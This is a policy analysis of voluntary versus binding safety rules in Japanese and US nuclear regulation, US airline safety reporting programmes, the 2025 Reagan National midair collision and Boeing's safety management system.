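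The inspections found the cracks, but TEPCO received the results and decided what to tell the ministry. An employee of a General Electric (GE) subsidiary, who had inspected the reactors alongside TEPCO's engineers, told the ministry the truth in 2000. The trade magazine Modern Power Systems criticised the ministry for taking no public action for two years, and its later article *More utilities drawn into inspection scandal* cites a source who said that officials did not approach GE until November 2001. According to *TEPCO, Credibility, and the Japanese Crisis*, a Japanese newspaper reported that the ministry had conspired with TEPCO to bury the story.

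Senior TEPCO executives left, and the company shut down all its reactors for checks. Severe-accident preparation stayed voluntary. From 2003 the government required operators to review each plant's safety every ten years, but not to reassess natural hazards. In 2007 the IAEA's reviewers suggested legal requirements for severe accidents, and the IAEA later found that the suggestion had led to no further work.

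### Fukushima and the inquiries

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut Fukushima Daiichi off from the grid while three reactors were running, and a tsunami of more than 15 metres flooded its backup power supplies. Damage to the fuel in Unit 1 began within about five hours. TEPCO had installed vents in the 1990s, but staff struggled to open them without power. They vented Unit 1 about 23 hours after the tsunami and never managed to vent Unit 2. They had no manual for venting in a total blackout and no procedure for pumping in water from fire engines, so they improvised both. Fuel melted in all three reactors, and more than 110,000 people had to leave their homes.

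The official inquiries agreed that voluntary preparation had failed. The government's Investigation Committee listed the "limitation of voluntary safety measures" among the causes and said regulators should set legal requirements where they saw a need. The IAEA concluded that MITI's 1992 request had produced only "limited voluntary actions", and that the lack of legal requirements contributed to TEPCO's poor preparation. The Japanese parliament's inquiry, NAIIC, reported in 2012 that the country's severe-accident measures had been practically ineffective. It called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

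A law might not have prevented the accident. If MITI had made its roadmap compulsory without changing its contents, operators would have had to prepare for mechanical failures and human error but could still have ignored tsunamis. The roadmap's omission of tsunamis contributed as much to the accident as its voluntary status.

### The American guidelines

American utilities made much the same promise. During the 1990s the industry wrote severe accident management guidelines, which tell staff what to do once they can no longer be sure of cooling the core. Every plant had voluntarily adopted them by the end of 1998, according to the NRC's *Closure of Tier 3 Additional Recommendation*. INPO regularly evaluated the plants and the NRC kept inspectors at each one, but the NRC's routine inspections did not cover the guidelines.

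After the Fukushima accident, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told its resident inspectors to examine the severe-accident measures it had left to plant operators. The NRC published the results for the country's 104 reactors on June 6, 2011, as percentages of plants.

| What the inspectors checked | Share of plants |
|---|---|
| Guidelines in place | 100% |
| Copy in the technical support centre, the best place for it | 97% |
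| Staff had received initial training | 92% |
| Copy in the control room | 89% |
| Copy in the emergency operations facility | 71% |
| Guidelines used periodically in emergency drills | 61% |
| Guidelines included in periodic review procedures | 42% |

Almost every plant had completed the one-time tasks, but far fewer had kept up the recurring ones. The NRC had no earlier count, so nobody can tell how many plants had stopped holding drills and how many had never started. Eric Leeds, who ran the NRC's reactor office, said many plants "have work to do" on training or updating.

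The other 58% of plants did not necessarily have outdated guidelines. The NRC's *Summary of Observations Temporary Instruction 2515/184* notes that plants seemed to update them when equipment changed, and that staff seemed properly trained. It describes "inconsistent implementation" but says that no single observation was a significant safety issue. Still, these plants were well run by most measures, with few emergency shutdowns, and they had not consistently kept their promise on the guidelines.

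Legally requiring measures did not guarantee that operators maintained them either. In the same spring, the NRC checked equipment and strategies that it already required for extreme events. Its *Summary of Observations Temporary Instruction 2515/183* reports a possible industry-wide trend of failing to maintain them.

Containment vents had a similar history. In 1989 the NRC encouraged owners of American reactors with the same early type of containment as Fukushima's to install stronger vents voluntarily. The owners installed vents of varying designs, and the NRC did not set a common requirement that they work in a long blackout.

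### What became law

The NRC made the hardware compulsory. In March 2012 it ordered plants to prepare strategies for surviving extreme external events, according to its *Update on Tier 1 Activities*. Other orders covered vents at the older boiling-water reactors and water-level instruments in spent-fuel pools. The NRC's 2019 rule, *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events*, turned the orders on strategies and pool instruments into general requirements. The commissioners approved it three to two and gave plants two years to comply, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Greenlights Final Rule Governing Nuclear Plant Mitigation of Severe Events*.

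The guidelines, however, stayed voluntary. NRC staff had proposed to make them a legal requirement, but the commissioners told staff to remove that provision when they acted on the draft on August 27, 2015 (NRC, *Commission Voting Record*, 2015). The NRC's "backfit" rule was an obstacle because it generally bars new demands on existing plants unless they bring a substantial gain in safety that justifies the cost. Such a gain is hard to demonstrate for paperwork and drills that matter only in a very rare accident. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, the campaign group that has also criticised INPO, objected that the NRC was "allowing the industry to regulate itself" (Union of Concerned Scientists, *NRC Rejects Recommendation to Require Nuclear Plant Owners to Establish Plans*). He was right about the legal position, but the commissioners also told staff to add periodic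 checks of the guidelines to the NRC's routine oversight. This dealt with the weakness that the 2011 inspection had exposed, without a new legal duty.

Japan went further, replacing NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission in September 2012 with a single Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), separate from the ministry that promotes nuclear power. Binding rules on severe accidents, long blackouts and the re-evaluation of natural hazards followed in 2013.

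### Were weak regulators the real cause?

Many critics of the Japanese system blame the regulators and treat the voluntary policy as a symptom. They have good evidence. NISA belonged to the ministry responsible for promoting nuclear power. Officials asked the utilities for arguments against a safety measure in 1992, sat on the whistleblower's report from 2000 to 2002, and did not press TEPCO over its tsunami estimates in 2009. Haruki Madarame, who chaired the Nuclear Safety Commission, told parliament in 2012 that "we wasted our time coming up with excuses" for not meeting global standards (quoted in Kingston, *Mismanaging Risk and the Fukushima Nuclear Crisis*).

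The IAEA's 2007 reviewers were less critical, judging NISA effectively independent of the ministry's energy-promotion agency in its decisions. They did want the law to state NISA's independence from the ministry more clearly. Their judgement looks generous given NISA's silence over the tsunami estimates two years later. The American case is a better objection. The NRC does not promote nuclear power and had closed Peach Bottom against its owner's wishes, yet it too left the guidelines out of its routine inspections for more than twelve years.

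Weak regulation and voluntary rules are also hard to separate, because a regulator close to the industry will tend to prefer requests to orders. But voluntary rules did not have to fail, even in Japan. Operators treated the Nuclear Safety Commission's other guides as requirements, although they were not laws, because NISA used them in its regulatory work. Neither country's regulator used severe-accident preparation in a comparable way. The lack of checking explains what the two countries had in common, while weak regulators help explain why Japan did so little when it received specific warnings.

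Binding rules bring a different danger, which is that operators may aim to satisfy the regulator's requirements and assume that this makes them safe. The Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026), an independent ten-year review, criticises this as "homework style" regulation. It also cites an earlier finding that, because the state set policy and private companies ran the plants, Japan's utilities could excuse themselves by saying they had met the government's standards.

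A recent scandal at Hamaoka, a plant on the coast of central Japan, shows that a company can cheat an independent regulator under binding rules. Chubu Electric applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart two reactors there. It told the NRA that, to estimate how strong an earthquake the reactors might face, it had generated 20 sets of simulated seismic waves and chosen the one closest to the average. In fact, employees picked the wave they wanted, then selected 19 others that made it look average. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reports that outside lawyers found improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments. Staff had felt pressure from senior management to manipulate the data, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026).

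Chubu did not admit that there might be a problem until January 2026, more than ten years after its first application. Yamaguchi (2026) reports in *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* that in September the company's president and chairman announced their resignations and the company withdrew both applications. The NRA's independence and legal powers had not made the company honest. But Chubu's reactors had been shut since 2011 and could not restart without the NRA's approval, whereas TEPCO had kept running reactors with cracks that the ministry did not know about.

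## Voluntary safety reporting by US airlines

TEPCO and Chubu Electric both withheld damaging findings from their regulators, and their staff had little to gain by being honest. Since the 1970s, American aviation has tried to give people a reason to report their own errors. Under what is known as voluntary disclosure, pilots, air traffic controllers and airlines that do so can expect lighter punishment or none. This helps regulators learn of errors that inspections could miss. An inspector can find a cracked pipe years after it cracked, but if two pilots descend too low, notice and climb back, nobody else may ever know.

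### Reporting to NASA

The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in April 1975. *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), traces the system to a 1974 airline crash, after which investigators found that people in the industry had not been sharing information. Pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and ground staff can report problems they caused or only saw.

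The FAA pays for the reporting system, but the space agency NASA runs it and cannot fine pilots or suspend their licences. *AC 00-46F* (2021), the FAA circular that sets out the system's rules, explains that having NASA handle the raw reports protects reporters' anonymity, so more people will report.

The reporter's name goes on a detachable strip, which NASA stamps and sends back as proof of filing. NASA's staff then remove anything that could identify people or companies and add the report to a public database. They also alert the authorities to hazards and publish newsletters that supply material for training.

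As NASA (2021) summarises the rule, the FAA will not use a report, or information derived from it, to discipline anyone. The FAA can still open a case and record a violation if it learns of the same mistake from another source, such as radar. However, it waives the fine or suspension if the breach was inadvertent, the pilot filed within ten days and the pilot has had no violation in the previous five years. The system does not cover accidents or crimes, so reporting one to NASA brings no protection. Pilots also cannot file for each other. *NASA clarifies its aviation safety reporting system* (Gilbert, 2007) reports that some pilots had been filing "on behalf of myself and the first officer", which left the first officer unprotected.

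Anonymity also has a cost. Once NASA has removed an airline's name, readers of the database cannot tell which company needs to change.

### Schemes inside the airlines

In the late 1990s the FAA began to introduce schemes in which the airline also learns of the mistake. Under the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), crew members report to their employer, and a committee from the company, the union and the FAA reviews the reports. The FAA agrees not to punish honest errors, even though it sees the reports. Air traffic controllers have a similar programme.

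The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) describes a 2017 case in which an airline crew mistakenly landed on a taxiway at an airport without a control tower. The crew reported themselves and explained that they could see only the taxiway lights. A flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights. The landing alone would have been enough to prove a violation, but the pilots' account helped the airport remove a hazard that could have misled the next crew.

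Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) helps airlines find some of the problems that crews don't notice or may be too embarrassed to report. An airline collects data from its aircraft's recorders after ordinary flights and searches the data for signs of trouble, such as collision-avoidance alarms.

Airlines send both kinds of data to a national pool called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). The MITRE Corporation, an outside contractor, removes identifying details and lets each member compare itself with the others. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates aviation accidents, describes the pool in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). Membership grew from 42 organisations in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines. One of those airlines told the NTSB that its data took three to six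 months to appear.

Under the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, an airline that discovers it has broken a rule tells the FAA and proposes a lasting fix. If the FAA accepts the disclosure, it imposes no penalty. This is riskier than offering immunity to a pilot, because a company can factor the offer into its decisions about whether to comply. In Viscusi and Zeckhauser's model of when firms comply, penalty-free disclosure cuts the cost of being caught almost to zero. The programme can therefore protect passengers only if the FAA insists on the fix.

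Some of the practices around voluntary reporting later became law. In 2015 the FAA gave scheduled airlines until March 2018 to set up a safety management system, a formal process for finding hazards, judging risks, acting on them and checking the result. The system had to include a confidential way for employees to raise concerns. All 70 airlines met the deadline. The rule did not cover manufacturers such as Boeing, which adopted a system voluntarily.

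### How CAST chooses a fix

Since 1997 the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) has brought together the FAA, NASA, the military, manufacturers, airlines and unions to decide how to address hazards found in such data. In the 30 months to January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, which killed 841 people. A White House commission responded with a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years.

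Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part in the work, described CAST's methods in AeroSafety World (2007). Members send senior officials who can commit their organisations to act. CAST has no legal power over its members, but it expects them all to support any measure the group agrees on. Members can speak in confidence, and nobody may pass on sensitive data without the owner's consent.

CAST's early work on controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew unknowingly flies an airworthy aircraft into the ground, set the pattern for its later work. An analysis team took ten well-documented accident reports from several countries. For each accident, it wrote out the sequence of events, marked every error or omission, including some the official investigators had not noted, and listed what might have prevented the accident. By November 1998 the team had identified 106 possible measures and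 scored each for effectiveness.

Another team then considered whether each measure was technically possible, affordable, workable in daily operations and quick enough to introduce. It also considered whether the public would accept the measure and whether CAST could avoid a long regulatory process. The team reduced the list to eight projects.

To rank projects, CAST's analysts weighted each past accident by its severity and estimated how much each project would have reduced the risk of that accident. As a simplified example, suppose a crash killed everyone on board and a new device would have had a 90% chance of preventing it. Once half the fleet carries the device, the analysts would credit the project with preventing 45% of those deaths (90% × 50%).

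One project was the terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS), a cockpit alarm for preventing controlled flight into terrain (CFIT). It looks ahead of the aircraft and so gives more warning than older equipment. In August 1999 the CFIT Joint Safety Implementation Team's *Implementation Plan for Terrain Avoidance Warning System (TAWS)* (1999) called for manufacturers and airlines to fit it to the whole US airline fleet and write procedures for using it. Adoption was not entirely voluntary, because the FAA had proposed making the equipment compulsory a year earlier, in the Federal Register (1998), and it issued the final rule in 2000. When CAST later wrote up the project, in a report available on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, no US-registered aeroplane with TAWS had had a CFIT crash.

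After TAWS was installed, ASIAS analysts learned through voluntary programmes that pilots thought some of its alarms were wrong or overcautious and were becoming desensitised to them. The analysts worked out what triggered the alarm when an aircraft was in no danger. CAST used their findings to develop two further measures, and the FAA says that reports of nuisance alarms then fell, though it gives no figure. These measures are better evidence for voluntary reporting than the original installation of TAWS, because no crash had exposed the fault and no rule was about to require a repair.

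By 2018 CAST's members had adopted more than 100 measures, and the latest 22 had come from ASIAS data. Airlines choose whether to adopt them, but FAA inspectors check that each airline has at least considered the risks CAST identified. If an airline has not, the FAA may watch it more closely.

CAST also favours measures that pay for themselves. It estimated its programme's cost at $540 million over 13 years and the savings from fewer accidents at more than $670 million a year. It left out expensive proposals that would have added little safety. That is sensible, but CAST's record therefore mostly shows what airlines will do voluntarily when safety measures cost them little.

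### The 83% fall in fatality risk

The FAA says that the fatality risk in US commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. Its *Key Federal Aviation Administration Safety Programs* (2016) attributes the fall to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) alone in one passage, and to CAST together with "new aircraft, regulations, and other activities" in another.

Fatality risk is the chance that a person on a randomly chosen flight will die in an accident. The ICAO's *Fatality Risk Overview*, from the UN's aviation agency, gives the formula:

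fatality risk = sum of the fractions of people on board killed in each accident ÷ number of flights.

An accident that kills everyone on board counts as 1, and one that kills a tenth of them counts as 0.1, whatever the size of the aircraft. Between 1987 and 2000, US airlines had 77 accidents that killed someone on board or destroyed the aircraft. These added up to 43.9 over about 118 million departures, equivalent to one accident that killed everyone on board for every 2.7 million departures. An 83% fall from that rate would mean one for every 16 million or so.

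The FAA's summaries do not show which years the 83% is based on or how much each cause contributed. CAST had earlier estimated a 73% reduction by 2007. Its analysts calculated how much of the risk from past accidents CAST's measures should have removed, rather than counting new accidents, so the result depends on their judgement of how well the measures worked.

Later accident figures suggest the improvement was real. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) counts 65 accidents and 13.9 full planeloads over 23 years. The annual rate fell from 3.1 planeloads in the earlier period to about 0.6, a drop of roughly 80% before adjusting for the number of flights. The number of accidents per year only halved, so much of the gain came from accidents killing a smaller share of the people on board. However, deadly crashes are so few that one more or one fewer near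 the end of a ten-year comparison could noticeably change the percentage.

Compulsory terrain alarms can explain only part of the fall. Flying into terrain accounted for 8.54 of the 43.9 planeloads, so preventing every such crash would have cut the total risk by about 19%, less than a quarter of the FAA's figure. Loss of control in flight accounted for 60% of the total. CAST's remedies for it included pilot training, better procedures and safer designs for new aircraft, so even a perfect breakdown by cause would not neatly separate the effect of CAST's work from that of better aeroplanes.

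Flying also became safer elsewhere. MIT professor Arnold Barnett calculated that the worldwide risk of death per passenger boarding halved between 1988–1997 and 1998–2007, according to MIT News. This suggests that US airlines would have improved considerably without CAST. But the comparison is imperfect because other countries copied CAST's work. China alone committed to 27 of its measures. CAST probably contributed substantially to the 83% reduction, but nobody has published a breakdown showing how much.

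### Southwest's uninspected aircraft

On March 14, 2007, Southwest Airlines discovered that it had missed compulsory inspections on 46 of its Boeing 737s. An FAA order required airlines to check the fuselages of older 737s for cracks every 4,500 flights. The order stemmed from a 1988 accident in which an Aloha Airlines 737 lost a large section of its fuselage at 24,000 feet and one person died.

The next day, Southwest told the FAA's principal maintenance inspector for the airline. The FAA's rules required Southwest to ground the aircraft, but the inspector did not tell it to. He encouraged the airline to file a voluntary disclosure instead, and the FAA accepted it on March 19. Southwest said then that it had inspected or grounded every affected aircraft.

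Southwest kept flying the uninspected aircraft after it first told the FAA about them. The US Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines and Use of Regulatory Partnership* (2008) found that they made 1,451 flights over the next eight days, carrying an estimated 145,000 passengers. Several passed more than once through airports where they could have been inspected. When Southwest checked the aircraft, it found cracks in five. The inspector general estimated that, over the whole period, uninspected aircraft had flown for up to nine months and carried 6 million people.

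Two FAA inspectors exposed the affair. One had raised concerns in 2003 about how Southwest followed such orders, and in 2006 he began urging the FAA to review the airline's whole system, which it had last reviewed in 1999. The FAA had also failed to complete 21 key inspections of the airline for at least five years.

After one of the whistleblowers spoke up, someone made an anonymous complaint against him. The FAA office's manager said the principal inspector had indicated that the complaint came from a Southwest representative. It was vague and nobody substantiated it, but the FAA took the whistleblower off oversight work for five months. By April 2007, FAA reviewers had found that the principal inspector was complicit in the flights, but the FAA only moved him to another office and took no enforcement action against Southwest until November.

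The inspector general blamed an "overly collaborative relationship" between Southwest and the FAA's local office. One inspector could both accept a disclosure and close the case. The Southwest manager who handled disclosures had worked for that inspector at the FAA and joined the airline within two weeks of leaving. The FAA had also launched a customer service initiative in 2003 that treated airlines, not passengers, as its customers.

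The disclosures were not producing lasting repairs either. Southwest broke four different safety orders eight times between December 2006 and the spring of 2008, although the FAA had repeatedly accepted its proposed solutions. Voluntary disclosure had become a formality for both the airline and the regulator. The FAA knew about the violation, but both sides filed paperwork while the aircraft kept flying.

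After the affair became public, the FAA proposed to fine Southwest more than $10 million and began reviewing other airlines' compliance. It fully accepted six of the inspector general's eight recommendations. From May 2008, a manager at the FAA's local office and a senior airline official had to sign each disclosure, and the FAA had to confirm the repair before closing the case. The FAA also began work on a rule that would bar former inspectors, for two years after they left the agency, from representing an airline they had overseen.

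But the FAA refused to rotate its supervisory inspectors between airlines. It objected to uprooting families and estimated that rotating principal inspectors alone would cost $12 million a year. The inspector general also wanted an independent office, reporting to the head of the FAA or the deputy, to investigate employees' safety concerns. The FAA instead offered a new internal reporting channel, which the inspector general rejected as another process within a system that did not work.

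The same local office later misused voluntary disclosure again. Investigators from the FAA's own audit office found that it had wrongly accepted several events, including two accidents in 2019, into a disclosure programme. The local office had also let Southwest fly 88 aircraft while knowing that required inspections were incomplete. The extra signatures had evidently not made it independent of the airline.

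### The helicopter route at Reagan airport

On the night of January 29, 2025, a PSA Airlines regional jet about to land on runway 33 at Washington's Reagan National Airport collided with a US Army helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The helicopter was using Route 4, an FAA route along the river's east bank with a ceiling of 200 feet. The NTSB calculated that a helicopter at 200 feet over the east bank would pass about 75 feet below a plane on a normal approach to runway 33. The gap was smaller if the helicopter drifted out over the water.

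Evidence of the danger already existed in several collections of data, which the NTSB brought together after the accident.

| Source | Who could see it | Close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports to airlines (ASAP) | Each airline; ASIAS in pooled form | 85, February 2020 to October 2024 |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | FAA air traffic staff and ASIAS | 26, January 2011 to August 2023 |
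| Controllers' compulsory reports | FAA air traffic staff and ASIAS | 90, March 2013 to March 2024 |
| Reports to NASA (ASRS) | The public | 33, 1988 to 2024 |
| Army near-miss reports | The Army | None, October 2019 to February 2025 |

The voluntary reports covered only a small part of the problem. Between October 2021 and December 2024, radar recorded 15,214 occasions when an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. That was about 390 a month, or 1.6% of all commercial flights to and from the airport.

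Most of those encounters were probably not near-collisions. Controllers are allowed to let pilots who can see each other keep their own distance, and the radar count includes such cases. But in 85 of the encounters, the aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

ASIAS analysts had noticed some risk near two bridges farther out from Reagan National, but they could not see the worse danger close to the runway in their data. A common measure of risk is how often airliners' collision-avoidance systems order pilots to climb or descend because a crash seems imminent. These orders were rarer near Reagan National than the national average, and the airport ranked 114th of 257. But the systems suppress the orders when a descending aircraft is below 900 feet, as landing aeroplanes were when they crossed Route 4. Milder alerts continue at lower heights, but about half of the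 airliners using the airport did not record them for FOQA.

No organisation outside the FAA had complete information. PSA reviewed its pilots' reports and its own alarms, but it could not see the radar data. The Army did not belong to ASIAS and did not monitor its helicopters' flight data for safety. Defence policy required this monitoring, but the programme had no funding. Helicopter crews often did not know that they had set off an airliner's alarm, because nobody routinely told them. One helicopter operator that did find out changed its procedures.

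The FAA's air traffic organisation had access to most of the data and also missed the risk. Its software flagged 874 potentially risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers mainly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and they classed none of the encounters as a near midair collision.

Controllers had also warned the FAA directly. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, controllers at the airport formed a working group, which proposed moving or removing the part of Route 4 beside the airport. The FAA did neither, and members of the group recalled getting no explanation. The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because it used that term for hazards on the ground. The NTSB found no evidence that the FAA's air traffic organisation had carried out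 the annual reviews of Washington's helicopter charts that FAA rules required.

The FAA's failure to act on the data it had was a larger problem than poor data sharing, though better sharing would have helped. The NTSB's case summary, *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, similarly includes the position of the route and the FAA's failure to review data or act on recommendations in the probable cause, and lists poor data sharing as a contributing factor. It also cites the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet, an overloaded control tower, and the Army's failure to warn pilots about altimeter errors.

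When an airline reports a hazard in its own operations, the FAA can press the airline to remove it. But in this case the FAA's own air traffic staff managed the route, and the office that oversaw them was also part of the FAA. Controllers told the NTSB that they felt comfortable filing voluntary reports. However, some air traffic staff feared retaliation for raising safety issues, and one specialist would not speak to investigators until she had retired.

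After the collision, the FAA restricted helicopter flights near the airport, and in March 2025 it removed the relevant section of Route 4 from its charts. It has since used radar data to look for similar conflicts elsewhere. In January 2026 the FAA announced a single safety management organisation to take over work that five of its branches had done separately. CAST and similar groups are now part of a new U.S. Aviation Safety Team, according to *CAST Safety Enhancements*.

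The NTSB issued 50 new recommendations that month, 33 of them to the FAA. It wants the FAA to define a close encounter objectively, publish a database of where such encounters happen, and promptly tell everyone involved in one. It also asked the transport department's inspector general to audit how air traffic facilities share safety data. The FAA's reorganisation may bring scattered data together, but the agency would still judge its own routes. A public database would let airlines, helicopter operators and reporters spot a dangerous cluster themselves and ask the FAA why it had not moved the route.

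## Boeing's voluntary safety management system

The FAA relies on industry for inspections as well as for reports. It must approve the design of every new airliner and the factory that builds it, and each finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate. Boeing's employees do much of this work on the FAA's behalf.

Congress has allowed this arrangement, known as delegation, since the 1920s. A 2005 rule change made it easier for the FAA to authorise a whole company to run its own certification unit, instead of appointing individual engineers. Boeing received this authority in 2009. Its unit has more than 1,000 members, who approve designs, witness tests and inspect parts. Boeing pays them, but in this role they represent the FAA and must act independently of the company.

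Boeing's safety management system is separate from delegation, which determines who may sign on the government's behalf. The system is supposed to help Boeing catch its own mistakes, whoever signs. Until 2024, no regulation required a manufacturer to have such a system.

In 2011 the Deepwater Horizon commission's *Changing Business as Usual* called the FAA's delegation to engineers employed by companies such as Boeing "a good example of industry and government 'sharing' experts". The commission was describing individual engineers and did not discuss the broader authority that Boeing itself had held for two years.

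### The 2015 pledge

In 2009 the FAA asked manufacturers whether it should make safety management systems compulsory. Boeing answered that it expected the benefits to its own safety and compliance "to be small". It said companies would ideally adopt such systems voluntarily, "obviating the need for regulatory action".

In December 2015 Boeing promised to adopt a safety management system as part of a deal to settle 13 FAA enforcement cases. Most involved apparent failures to correct problems. Boeing paid $12 million and faced up to $24 million more if it missed its targets over the next five years. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Boeing to pay $12M to settle U.S. jet safety cases* (2015) described the payment as the most an aircraft manufacturer had ever paid the FAA in an enforcement action.

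Boeing's pledge to run a safety management system was voluntary only in the sense that no regulation required it. The FAA's *Settlement Agreement* (2015) says that Boeing's commitments went beyond the rules, but it made them contractually binding. Boeing would apply the system to all its work on design, production and delegated certification. It would assess each newly identified safety issue with the FAA's risk model and send the agency the result within ten working days. It would consider regulatory compliance when evaluating managers. Every factory worker authorized to stamp records confirming that a job was done would take a course every two years on stamping them accurately.

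By 2020 the FAA had accepted that the system met FAA and international standards. Yet in February 2021 it charged Boeing $5.4 million of the deferred penalty, less than a quarter of the maximum, because Boeing had missed some of its targets and some managers had not given compliance enough priority (FAA, 2021). Boeing paid another $1.21 million to settle two cases in which the FAA alleged undue pressure on, or interference with, its delegated staff. The FAA had proposed a penalty of $184,522 in one of these cases, according to its *2021 Signed Interference Settlement Agreement* (2021).

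### What the FAA missed on the 737 MAX

While the settlement was in force, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor wrongly indicated that it was too high.

The FAA had approved the aircraft in 2017 without fully understanding MCAS. The transport department's inspector general examined how this happened in reports from 2020 and 2021. Boeing had first presented the software as a modest change to an existing system. In 2016, after flight tests, it gave MCAS much more power over the aircraft's tail and let it operate at lower speeds. The FAA's flight-test staff knew of the change, but the agency failed to share this information internally. Boeing also failed to send the details to the FAA's certification engineers,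 and key engineers told the inspector general that they had been unaware of the change. By then the FAA had delegated most of the aircraft's certification plans to Boeing's unit.

In its final report, published in September 2020, the Democratic majority on the House transportation committee described a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly. The pilot considered the result potentially catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. Several of the delegated staff knew about the session, but the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA.

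The committee also obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the delegated staff who responded, 39% had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. People who had felt pressure may have been more likely to respond, and the survey cannot show that pressure affected any decision about MCAS. But Boeing knew of a serious threat to its testers' independence the same year it made MCAS more powerful. Its new safety management system was supposed to cover both problems.

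The committee blamed faulty engineering assumptions, Boeing's lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. It also uncovered an FAA estimate, made after the first crash, that without a fix the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA had used the risk model that Boeing had agreed to use in 2015. It still let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came about three months later.

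Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law allowed larger fines for pressuring delegated staff. It also required the FAA to begin making safety management systems compulsory for manufacturers and required an expert review of Boeing's safety culture.

### The expert panel

The review panel included specialists from NASA and the FAA, among them the manager of an FAA office that oversaw Boeing. It worked from March 2023 to February 2024 and published its conclusions in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*.

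The panel compared what Boeing had written about safety with what its employees knew. It reviewed more than 4,000 pages of company documents and seven surveys by Boeing and two unions. It also held more than 250 interviews of at least an hour each with FAA staff and with Boeing employees, from line workers to a board member.

Confidentiality agreements kept Boeing's documents out of the panel's published report. The panel wrote that "many" or "a majority" of employees lacked some piece of knowledge, but gave no percentages. Boeing arranged the interviews, and some employees said the company's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. If the briefings had any effect, they probably made employees less critical, so they are not a strong reason to doubt the panel's unfavourable findings.

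As written, Boeing's safety management system followed the international and FAA frameworks, but many employees could not explain the system's purpose or procedures. The documents were complicated and kept changing. Boeing described the changes made to its main safety management manual between 2022 and 2023 only as "Major Rewrite". It counted how many people had completed the training but did not measure whether they could apply what they had been taught. Employees in every kind of job doubted that the system would last.

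The reporting channels were just as confusing. Boeing launched a confidential portal called Speak Up in 2019, but employees distrusted its anonymity and preferred to tell their managers. Telling a manager can get a problem fixed quickly, but managers did not consistently enter these reports into the safety management system, so the company could miss a pattern spread across several teams. A manager might also have to investigate a report from within their own chain of command while having power over the pay and promotion of the people involved.

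Boeing had reorganised its certification unit to separate it from the design engineers. The panel thought this had reduced opportunities for interference, but some engineers in the unit had little contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. Their company supervisors could still influence their pay and careers. The panel asked for measurements showing whether these reforms worked, but Boeing supplied none.

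Executives had little financial reason to notice the gap. Product safety made up about 4% of their annual bonus for 2022. A separate long-term incentive programme required them to complete safety management training, so it again rewarded attendance.

The panel found some progress. The training had become more practical each year, and a "champions" programme taught groups of employees who then taught their colleagues. The system was therefore more than a show of compliance, but Boeing could document its activities far better than their effects. The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing alone. The FAA agreed with all of them in September 2024, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

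### The door plug

On January 5, 2024, as the expert panel was finishing its work, the cover over an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 at about 16,000 feet. The crew landed safely with all 177 people on board. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported.

Four bolts should have held the panel, known as a door plug, in place, but workers at Boeing's factory had removed them during a repair and never put them back. Boeing's procedures allowed only specific technicians to open or close a plug, but none of them was on shift when someone closed this one. Nobody had properly recorded the work, so no quality inspector knew to check it, according to the NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*. Boeing had promised in 2015 to train workers to stamp records accurately,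 but that training cannot help if nobody creates a record.

The NTSB concluded in June 2025 that the probable cause of the accident was Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight to its factory workers. It also criticised the FAA's surveillance. *Alaska Flight 1282 Probe Spotlights Boeing And FAA Shortcomings* (Broderick) reports that Boeing and the FAA had both known of chronic problems at the company. The board judged Boeing's voluntary safety management system inadequate in the two years before the accident, and noted that the FAA had not formally overseen it. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the deficiencies "should have been evident to Boeing" and to the FAA, Michigan Public (2025) reported.

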